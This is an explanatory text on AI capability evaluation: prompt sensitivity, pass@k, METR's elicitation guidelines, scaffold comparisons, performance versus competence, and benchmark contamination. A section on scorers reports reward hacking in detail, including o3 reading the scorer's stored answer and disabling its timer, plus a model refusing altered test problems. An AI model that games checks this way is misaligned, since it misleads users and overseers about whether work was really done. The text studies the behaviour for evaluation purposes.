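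Current models can still get a question wrong because of details that look irrelevant. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and did far better on the other three. Such failures would probably be rarer on typical questions in the domain, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

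Scores on open-ended tasks can shift with the wording of the prompt, because there is no answer key to keep them stable. *AlienBench* (2026) scores descriptions of imaginary alien creatures for structural novelty. With the original wording, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra 3.07. With a wording that said the creature had "evolved" on its planet, Claude scored 4.50 and Astra 5.07. Each result comes from only ten responses, and "evolved" arguably changes the task, but someone who had used only one wording would have had no reason to suspect that the other would reverse the ranking.

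An evaluator can often sample prompt wordings without extra runs by randomly assigning a wording to each task. The average score then fits a claim about ordinary use. For developers who will build a product around a single prompt, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using the score from the best wording, since those developers can also search for a good one. The evaluator should choose that wording on separate tasks, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 12 wordings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the top score will be about 5 points above the average.

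It also helps to distinguish rewording a request from changing the permitted method. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompt variants for reasoning questions: a plain request, the instruction moved to the front, three worked examples, an instruction to think step by step, and no instruction at all. The worked examples and the step-by-step instruction give the model extra help, so score differences on those two variants don't only reflect sensitivity to wording.

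If a language model grades the answers, the grading prompt is also just one of many that could have been used. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 grading prompts and found no feature of the wording that consistently made different judges agree more.

### Success in k attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success, usually called pass@k, is therefore

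pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.02 and k is 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a model that fails on nearly every attempt can still be very likely to succeed at least once.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting the average success rate of a whole suite into it will overstate the result. If a model never solves one task and solves another 4% of the time, the average p is again 0.02, but the chances of at least one success in 100 attempts are 0% and 98%. The average of those is 49%, while the formula gives 87% for a p of 0.02.

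In practice, the evaluator makes n attempts at each task, counts c successes, and works out how often a random k of those attempts would include at least one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two successes in six attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 1/15, or 93%.

A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Whether that 87% counts as a capability depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. In formal mathematics, a proof-checker can identify the one valid proof among a hundred, so the model and the checker together can solve the problem, at a hundred times the cost of a single attempt. But if the model produces a hundred versions of a company's accounts and two are correct, a user who doesn't have the evaluator's answer key and picks one at random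 has only a 2% chance of getting a correct set.

Even an accurate checker may accept too many wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. In 100 attempts, the checker will accept about two correct answers and one wrong one on average, so about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a 99.7% chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts, so getting one right is not evidence of ability.

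The attempts must also be harmless, because an agent can throw away a failed proof but can't always take back a payment. More attempts also help little when the same thing misleads the model each time. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted everyday hazards in agents' tasks, such as an email from a friend asking for something the user had not authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the tasks on a single try without the hazards, but only 44% with them, even when it had four tries.

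Giving a model more attempts is also different from giving it more steps within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures the two separately with pass@(k, T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds of tool use in each. A model that isn't allowed to query a database is unlikely to find the amount of an invoice stored there, even in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who reports only a total budget can't tell whether more attempts or more steps helped.

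### Tasks a model never solves and tasks it solves sometimes

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model is unable to do some tasks or is just unreliable. A model that averages 50% might solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt, or it might solve each task on half of its attempts. The first model would be useful for the tasks it can do, but everything the second produced would need checking.

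A companion measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ for a task with success rate p. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model, which separates the tasks a model always solved from those it solved sometimes or never. Qwen3.8-27B solved 10.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and 10.7% on none. It solved the other 78% sometimes, so its average of 51.7% mostly reflects unreliability. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the study, averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time.

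The newest models show a milder version of this on easy questions. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they reliably solved only 86% of the question families. Solving a family reliably meant answering four questions correctly on four attempts each. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six recorded attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

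"Never solved" always means "not solved in the attempts we made". After k failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 39% after six attempts, 14% after 20 and 1.2% after 256. A model that fails six times could therefore still succeed often enough for many users to notice. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used 256 attempts for this reason in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They needed some threshold because a language model, like Harding and Sharadin's random program, could in principle print almost any text.

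The distinction is also weak evidence of what training might fix. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with two small models, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on questions that the model already solved fairly often, but hardly changed it on those the model had never solved. Other training can add new knowledge, however, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

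### METR's guidelines for elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. METR has published elicitation guidelines for judging what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work. It gives three reasons for not just scoring the model as it is: someone may steal or retrain it, users will try many approaches that the evaluator did not think of, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the test while keeping most of the ability.

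The evaluator starts with basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available. The next step is to run the model on a development set, which is a group of tasks kept apart from the test set, and read through the failures. METR sorts these by whether more elicitation would fix them:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. The scaffold may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have refused, or given up with most of its budget left.
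- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or lose track of information from earlier in a long task.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that could do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

The evaluator improves the prompts, scaffold or training on the development set until they have worked on every major type of failure, or on the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on the test set. If a spurious failure occurs there, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can treat a tradeoff as either spurious or real, provided they decided which while still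 working on the development set.

Keeping the development tasks separate from the test tasks matters because an evaluator who tunes a scaffold on the test tasks is partly fitting it to those tasks. METR lists a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign of overfitting. Other warning signs are failures on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation, and a score that falls after the evaluator reruns "spurious" failures, which suggests somebody is gaming the result. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check the reason given for each failure.

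Counting a spurious failure as a success seems too generous in most cases, since a model that refused might have failed the task anyway. Rerunning the task takes more work but settles whether it would have. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested the categories.

The categories also don't suit every claim. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, because a model should not refuse a harmless question. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's share of reliably solved families from 67.4% to 63.0%. Under METR's guidelines, they would be spurious, and the evaluator would correct for them. Both are reasonable, since Kelly and colleagues want to know what a user gets and METR wants to know what the model could do. (Elicitation has a further role in supporting claims of inability.)

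Some spurious failures come from the evaluator's setup. The guidebook by Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that many models do terribly if the evaluator ignores the message format they were designed for or forgets to remove their reasoning before scoring the answer.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR measures time horizons mostly with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, other copies propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. Skeptics asked whether the companies' own coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would do much better than these scaffolds, since the companies had put far more work into their agents.

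METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared the results of running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with METR's existing results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The researcher checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the companies' agents. Some runs had failed only because the scoring program rejected correct answers with extra spaces, so the researcher rescored them. Raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million tokens (pieces of text) to 32 million barely changed the result. The lack of improvement may be because people normally use these agents interactively, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended its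 runs by offering further help.

This makes it less likely that METR's choice of scaffold badly understates the horizons of those two models. It doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because horizon estimates have wide error bars and the test could have missed a considerable difference. The researcher also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which fits the low agreement between scaffolds on some agent leaderboards. The models are now a year old, and their successors may respond differently to scaffolds.

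### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move without tools.

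Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The Apple team saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the long puzzles tested how much a model could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles that the models failed were also impossible. When Lawsen instead asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked. This test was small, though, and Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

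The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it affects only one of the four kinds of puzzle. The objection about length is weaker, because at roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 the models had. The result with programs is the most important, but defenders of the Apple paper can fairly reply that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A model may have recalled the program, and writing it doesn't show that the model could follow the steps itself.

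Accumulated errors explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle with seven disks 88% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time, and with fifteen practically never. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the model would still make errors carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, but METR's guidelines treat giving up with budget left as a spurious failure.

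The original experiment is therefore evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a thousand steps by hand, but not that they were unable to solve the puzzle in ordinary use, where a user would accept a program. Neither side's test settles whether the models could "reason" in general.

Later work shows how much the scaffold matters on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues asked a small model for one move at a time, using fresh calls, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake.

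Current models are also much more reliable without such help than earlier models were, at least on short procedures. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools, and GPT-6.2 Astra still reliably solved 98% of the families of math and algorithmic questions. Of 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure correctly, 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. These questions take a person about a minute, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would make a thousand moves in a row. A puzzle like this is no longer much of a test when the evaluator allows tools, since the best agents now complete programming tasks that take people days.

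## Whether the method used matters, or only the result

Several models wrote working programs for the Tower of Hanoi, but the programs did not show whether the models had worked out the solution or remembered it. Most scores don't show this either, because most scorers check only the final answer.

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 1,000 random multiplications of three-digit numbers. One model does long multiplication and gets one single-digit product in a thousand wrong. Each problem needs nine such products, so the model solves about 99% of the problems, ignoring addition errors. The other model has memorized all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers and scores 100%. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred single-digit products, so the calculating model would still solve about 90% of such problems, while the memorizing model would solve none. The three-digit test therefore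 ranks the two models in the wrong order for anyone who wants to multiply longer numbers.

A cue in the data can have the same effect as a memorized answer, as when Kevin sorts vases by their condition. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answers in the data and fails when it no longer does.

### Success without competence, and failure despite it

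Performance is what a system does on a particular test, and competence is the ability or knowledge behind it. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that inferring competence from performance can go wrong in two ways. A model may succeed without using the ability the evaluator had in mind. It may also have the ability but fail because the task makes some other demand that it can't meet. For example, a model may multiply correctly but write the answer in a format the scorer rejects.

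Undeserved failure can be common. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) studied it in 12 models that handle images and video as well as text. They split ten complex tasks into 46 steps and compared how well the models did with and without correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt. On tasks that required high-level reasoning, supplying those answers raised the success rate from 41% to 72%, which removed about half of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, nearly three-quarters of the errors remained, so the models more likely lacked the spatial and temporal abilities those tasks required.

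An evaluator who saw only the 41% would probably have blamed the models' reasoning, though many of the mistakes came in earlier steps. But supplying *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also improved the reasoning results for 10 of the 12 models. So part of the gain probably comes from having the steps laid out in the prompt, and the experiment may overstate how much the earlier mistakes hurt.

### Scoring the rule and the answer separately

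The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside". It has 480 test grids, three for each of its 160 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 25% of the test grids, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

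Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three later models on ConceptARC: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule in words. One version of the puzzles gave each grid as a block of digits, with one digit for each color, and the other showed it as a picture. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the idea the puzzle's designer intended, those that fit the examples through some unintended pattern, and those that didn't fit the examples. For comparison, they had rules and answers from people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

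In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave that rule, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their color, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fits all the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels. In another puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude instead chose the color that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which would have worked on that puzzle's other test grids too.

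With text and Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. However, about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people, or 9% excluding rules that nobody could classify.

With pictures, the models' accuracy collapsed, but their rules held up better. The table gives the share of all 480 test grids on which each model produced the right grid and the share on which it stated the intended rule. (The text figures for rules combine the study's separate percentages for right and wrong grids.)

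| Model, with Python tools | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate competence when the puzzles are in text and understate it when they are in pictures. The results for o3 and Gemini fit this well. But on the text puzzles, Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. It stated the rule as often as o3 did, even though its grid accuracy was 20 points lower. Formatting explains part of that gap, since accepting other layouts would have raised Claude's accuracy to 59.2%.

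An unintended rule isn't a mistake, because the examples support it and a solver can only guess which rule the designer had in mind. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people given blocks of digits might have used them as numbers. The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, its rule fell into the same category all three times in just over half the cases, although the overall rates were stable. The results therefore describe a model's tendencies but don't establish that it has a fixed method for each puzzle.

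### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models from early 2026 on 400 ARC puzzles. Besides producing the usual output grid, the models had to use each rule in five other ways:

- write it as a program
- judge whether five pairs of grids followed it
- make up a new example
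- repair a broken example
- work backward from an output to a possible input

The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five of the other tests for only 21% to 58%. This drop is partly expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one, so the change in ranking is more informative. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on output grids, 73% to 63%, but did worse at passing all five other tests, 21% to 39%. Someone who wanted a model that could reuse a rule would have chosen the wrong one by looking only at the grids.

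The study also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The model also got each question in a fresh conversation, so it never saw the program it was contradicting and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

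Another approach is to test the same rule on more grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles and all ten for 23%. If it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten grids for 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest, whereas if its successes had been independent, it would have solved all ten for about 1%.

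The model therefore often got some grids right and others wrong. It could have been using a partial rule or a shortcut, but it could also have had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. A model that has the right rule and copies out each grid correctly 90% of the time will get all ten grids in a puzzle right only 35% of the time.

### When the scorer accepts what the user would not

Models can also get a high score by satisfying the scorer without serving the purpose of the task, which is called reward hacking. In an example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer and compared the program's output with it. The program o3 wrote searched the running scoring code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a function the scorer needed to measure the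 running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3's runs on HCAST, a large suite of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, occurring in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring code, though those tasks may also be harder, and the scaffolds differed.

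Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" all ten times. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. An evaluator therefore can't rely on instructions alone to control which methods a model uses.

METR checks for successful hacks and excludes them from the capability results it reports. It is hard to know what should replace them, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR had this difficulty when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol. As with spurious failures, the best solution is probably to fix the flaw and run the task again. The hack is also evidence of a capability, such as finding weaknesses in software, even if the evaluator didn't set out to measure it.

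A scorer can also accept inadequate work when the model hasn't cheated. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution passes if the changed code passes automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 of these problems, from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

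They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were far from consistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The models' acceptance rates were an average of 24 points below their automated test scores after the adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

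The maintainers rejected some solutions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests missed real defects. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Whether bad style should count as failure depends on the claim being made, since someone who needs a bug fixed by tonight may not care about style.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. SWE-bench's tests looked nearly complete, because the maintainers checked 27 problems and found acceptable solutions among the rejected ones for only one. By the maintainers' standards, however, the tests were far from sound.

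METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Human developers usually get feedback and try again, while the models had only one attempt, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is over a year old. OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for a different reason. It explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

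### Finding out which method a model used

The most direct way to check which method a model used is to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. METR looked for reward hacking by inspecting runs with unusually high scores, and separately by having another model flag suspicious transcripts. It compared these methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. Both methods caught the same two cases, the flagging model alone caught two more, and the check on high scores alone caught one more. If the two methods miss cases independently, there were probably about six cases in all (3 × 4 / 2), five of which were found. With so few cases, this estimate is very rough.

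Transcripts can also be hard to interpret. In some runs, a model tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR was unsure whether to call this cheating. More seriously, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. METR also warns that if developers penalize models whenever a monitor catches them cheating, the models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

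A step-level rubric scores each stage of the work as well as the result. For a bookkeeping task, it might check whether the agent opened the bank statement, matched each payment and investigated the differences. This can expose a right answer that the agent reached by guessing. But a rubric covers only the steps its author thought of, so it can penalize a valid method they didn't expect. It also doesn't show which step decided the outcome. Hu and colleagues found that the step whose correction helped most was rarely the one on which the models scored worst.

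An evaluator who suspects two particular methods can alter the input so that only one of them still works. For example, a model can't look up the product of two ten-digit numbers in a table of three-digit products. In the puzzle about the stack, the evaluator could make the bottom shape the one that best fills its box, and Claude's rule would then pick the wrong shape. The altered task may also be harder in other ways, so a failure doesn't prove that the model was using the shortcut, and a success rules out only the shortcut the evaluator had in mind. *EvilGenie* (2025) instead leaves the shortcut open by adapting 154 hard programming problems so that models can cheat, and then tests ways to detect the cheating.

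Evaluators can also remove a suspected cue and keep everything else the same. After seeing models treat the digits that stand for colors as numbers, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "&" and "@" in a small experiment with GPT-5.2. On the original ARC puzzles, the model scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its average accuracy fell from about 23% to about 15%. The model seems to have relied partly on the digits, but without them it still scored more than four-fifths as high on the original puzzles. Some of the drop may also have occurred because blocks of symbols are less familiar to a model than blocks of digits.

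The easiest method is to ask the model for its rule. In the ConceptARC study, the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers could check, whether or not the grid was right. This makes it less likely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but it doesn't prove that the model used them, because a model could find the answer in one way and then describe a different rule that happens to fit. If the model writes its rule as a program, the evaluator can test it on new inputs, but this tests the program rather than how the model itself solves puzzles.

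Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity instead. Mondorf and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B as it worked on different puzzles. In 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than two that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the activity contains information about the operation beyond how the grids look. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

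### Three views of one multiplication test

Some people think only the result matters, and they are right when the claim is that a model can multiply three-digit numbers. The evaluator can estimate how often the model succeeds without knowing its method, provided the test problems are no more likely than the rest to be in any table the model has memorized. If the table lacks a tenth of the products, the model will fail about 100 of the evaluator's 1,000 problems, which are a random sample of the 810,000 possible ones. Similarly, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepts is valid no matter how Claude and Alpöge found it.

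This view works less well when the scorer checks less than the user wants, as with o3's graphics program and the code that maintainers rejected. It also fails when the claim goes beyond the tasks the evaluator sampled from, as most capability claims do. Sometimes people also want the method itself. Sunehag points out that a proof found by extensive search may give mathematicians nothing they can reuse on related problems.

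In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2025), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that evaluators shouldn't dismiss a method that works just because people don't use it. To multiply 13 by 24, for example, a model might repeatedly halve 13, dropping any remainder, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1, and repeatedly double 24 to get 24, 48, 96 and 192. It would then add the doubled numbers paired with odd numbers, 24 + 96 + 192, to get the right answer, 312. A rubric based on the method taught in schools would give the model no marks, even though its method works for numbers of any length.

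Memorization is not a sign of incompetence either. Long multiplication relies on a memorized table of single-digit products. A model that had memorized all the three-digit products could multiply longer numbers efficiently by splitting them into three-digit blocks and looking up the product of each pair.

Beger and colleagues agree that non-human reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. They object to citing ARC scores as evidence of *humanlike* abstraction, because a right answer alone can't support that claim. This is a good reply, but it applies only to claims about humanlike thinking. A company that wants its invoices processed has little reason to care whether the model reasons as a person would.

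According to a third view, the method matters because it helps predict how a model will do on cases nobody has tested. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, take a similar position on evaluating awareness in artificial systems. They want evaluations to predict performance on tasks while describing systems in terms of more general abilities. In the multiplication example, three models with nearly perfect scores on three-digit problems would support quite different claims:

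| Method | Can multiply three-digit numbers | Can multiply much longer numbers | Can multiply without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Yes | Yes, with more errors as the numbers grow | Yes |
| Table of three-digit products, used only for lookup | Yes | No | Only three-digit numbers |
| Calculator | Yes, with the calculator | Yes, with the calculator | Unknown |

Whether the calculator's answers count as the model's own depends on which tools the claim includes.

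This third view seems the most useful for claims of general capability, and it explains what is right about the other two. If the evaluator has sampled a domain properly, knowing the method adds little to a claim about that domain, and an unusual method is as good as a human one if it generalizes as far. The experiment with symbols is a small example of a successful prediction. The rules that older models stated on ConceptARC suggested that digits mattered, and a newer model then did worse on other puzzles when they were presented without digits.

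Such predictions are only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of the method, which is usually uncertain. When new cases are quick to run, testing them directly is better. A hundred ten-digit multiplications would expose the memorizing model in minutes, without anyone reading a transcript. Studying the method is more worthwhile when each new case would take weeks to run, or when a failure would do real damage.

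## Testing on tasks the model has not been prepared for

A held-out test uses material that the developer kept out of the model's training and tuning. Ten-digit multiplications are a simple example for the model that had memorized the three-digit products. Some held-out tests are further than others from what the model has practiced, and this distance affects which claims a good score can support.

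### Four distances from the training data

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of bank reconciliations. An evaluator could then test it on any of these:

| What is new | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instances from a known template | A reconciliation from the training data with other names and amounts | The model has more than a list of stored answers |
| Templates | A reconciliation in two currencies | The model can do reconciliations in general |
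| Task families | Payroll | The model can do bookkeeping it has not practiced |
| Domains | Scheduling nurses in a hospital | The model can handle unfamiliar kinds of work |

Suppose the model scores 95% on reconciliation with new amounts, 90% on reconciliation with two currencies, 55% on payroll and 20% on nurses' schedules. An evaluator who stopped after the two-currency test would have strong evidence about reconciliation but almost none about the rest of bookkeeping. A claim about general capability covers task families that nobody will test, so the best evidence for it comes from several families and domains that the developer didn't prepare the model for.

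In practice, evaluators often don't know which row of the table they are in. Payroll is a new family only if the developer didn't train on it, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. (METR's leave-one-family-out check is a different thing, since it holds families back from a fitted curve and not from the AI model.)

### How tests stay unseen, and how they leak

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. Evaluators have several ways to prevent it, and all of them can fail.

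The most obvious way to test a model on unfamiliar questions is to keep the questions private. But to test a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, and the company could then train on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, accepted this risk because they believed that companies don't typically train on such data. They also kept a few finished problems in reserve in case they were wrong. Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and sometimes an AI developer owns the test. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private, but Google researchers wrote it, and Google's models are among those it tests. There is no sign that this helped Google, since OpenAI's models took the top two places.

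Evaluators can also write tasks after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This matters a great deal in forecasting, where a model may already know what happened. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were up to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions from before their cutoff. On later questions, the lead of cloud models over locally run ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. The protection ends when the next model trains on newer data, and even a new problem may closely resemble one in an old textbook.

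A program can generate endless variants of a problem by putting new names and numbers into a template. Because the template stays the same, a model that has learned it will pass. The new numbers may also make the problems harder.

Another option is to rewrite a public test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME math exam in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 53% for one open model and 47% for another. Most closed models lost little accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Developers can also train on rewritten questions, deliberately or not. They commonly filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but a paraphrase will pass that filter. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) simulates this by training models on test questions with new wording but the same numbers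 and answers.

The strictest method is to use a test set once and then retire it, so that nobody can tune a model to the questions it will be tested on. However, the evaluator can't rerun the test if the software breaks. They must also write a new set for the next model, and the two sets may not be equally difficult.

Repeated submissions can reveal the answers to a private test even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and developers see only their total score. A developer submits a set of answers, changes one, and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After at most 101 submissions, the developer has the whole answer key. Few developers would do this on purpose, but anyone who tests many versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer uses the scores in a similar but weaker way. It helps to limit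 the number of submissions and to rank the final entries on a second set of questions whose scores were withheld during the contest.

### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school math problems from 2021. By 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it, and many people suspected contamination. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people write a new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks, which included having a second person solve each problem without seeing the answer. Zhang and colleagues then discarded more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

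This matching is the study's main strength. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was probably no harder.

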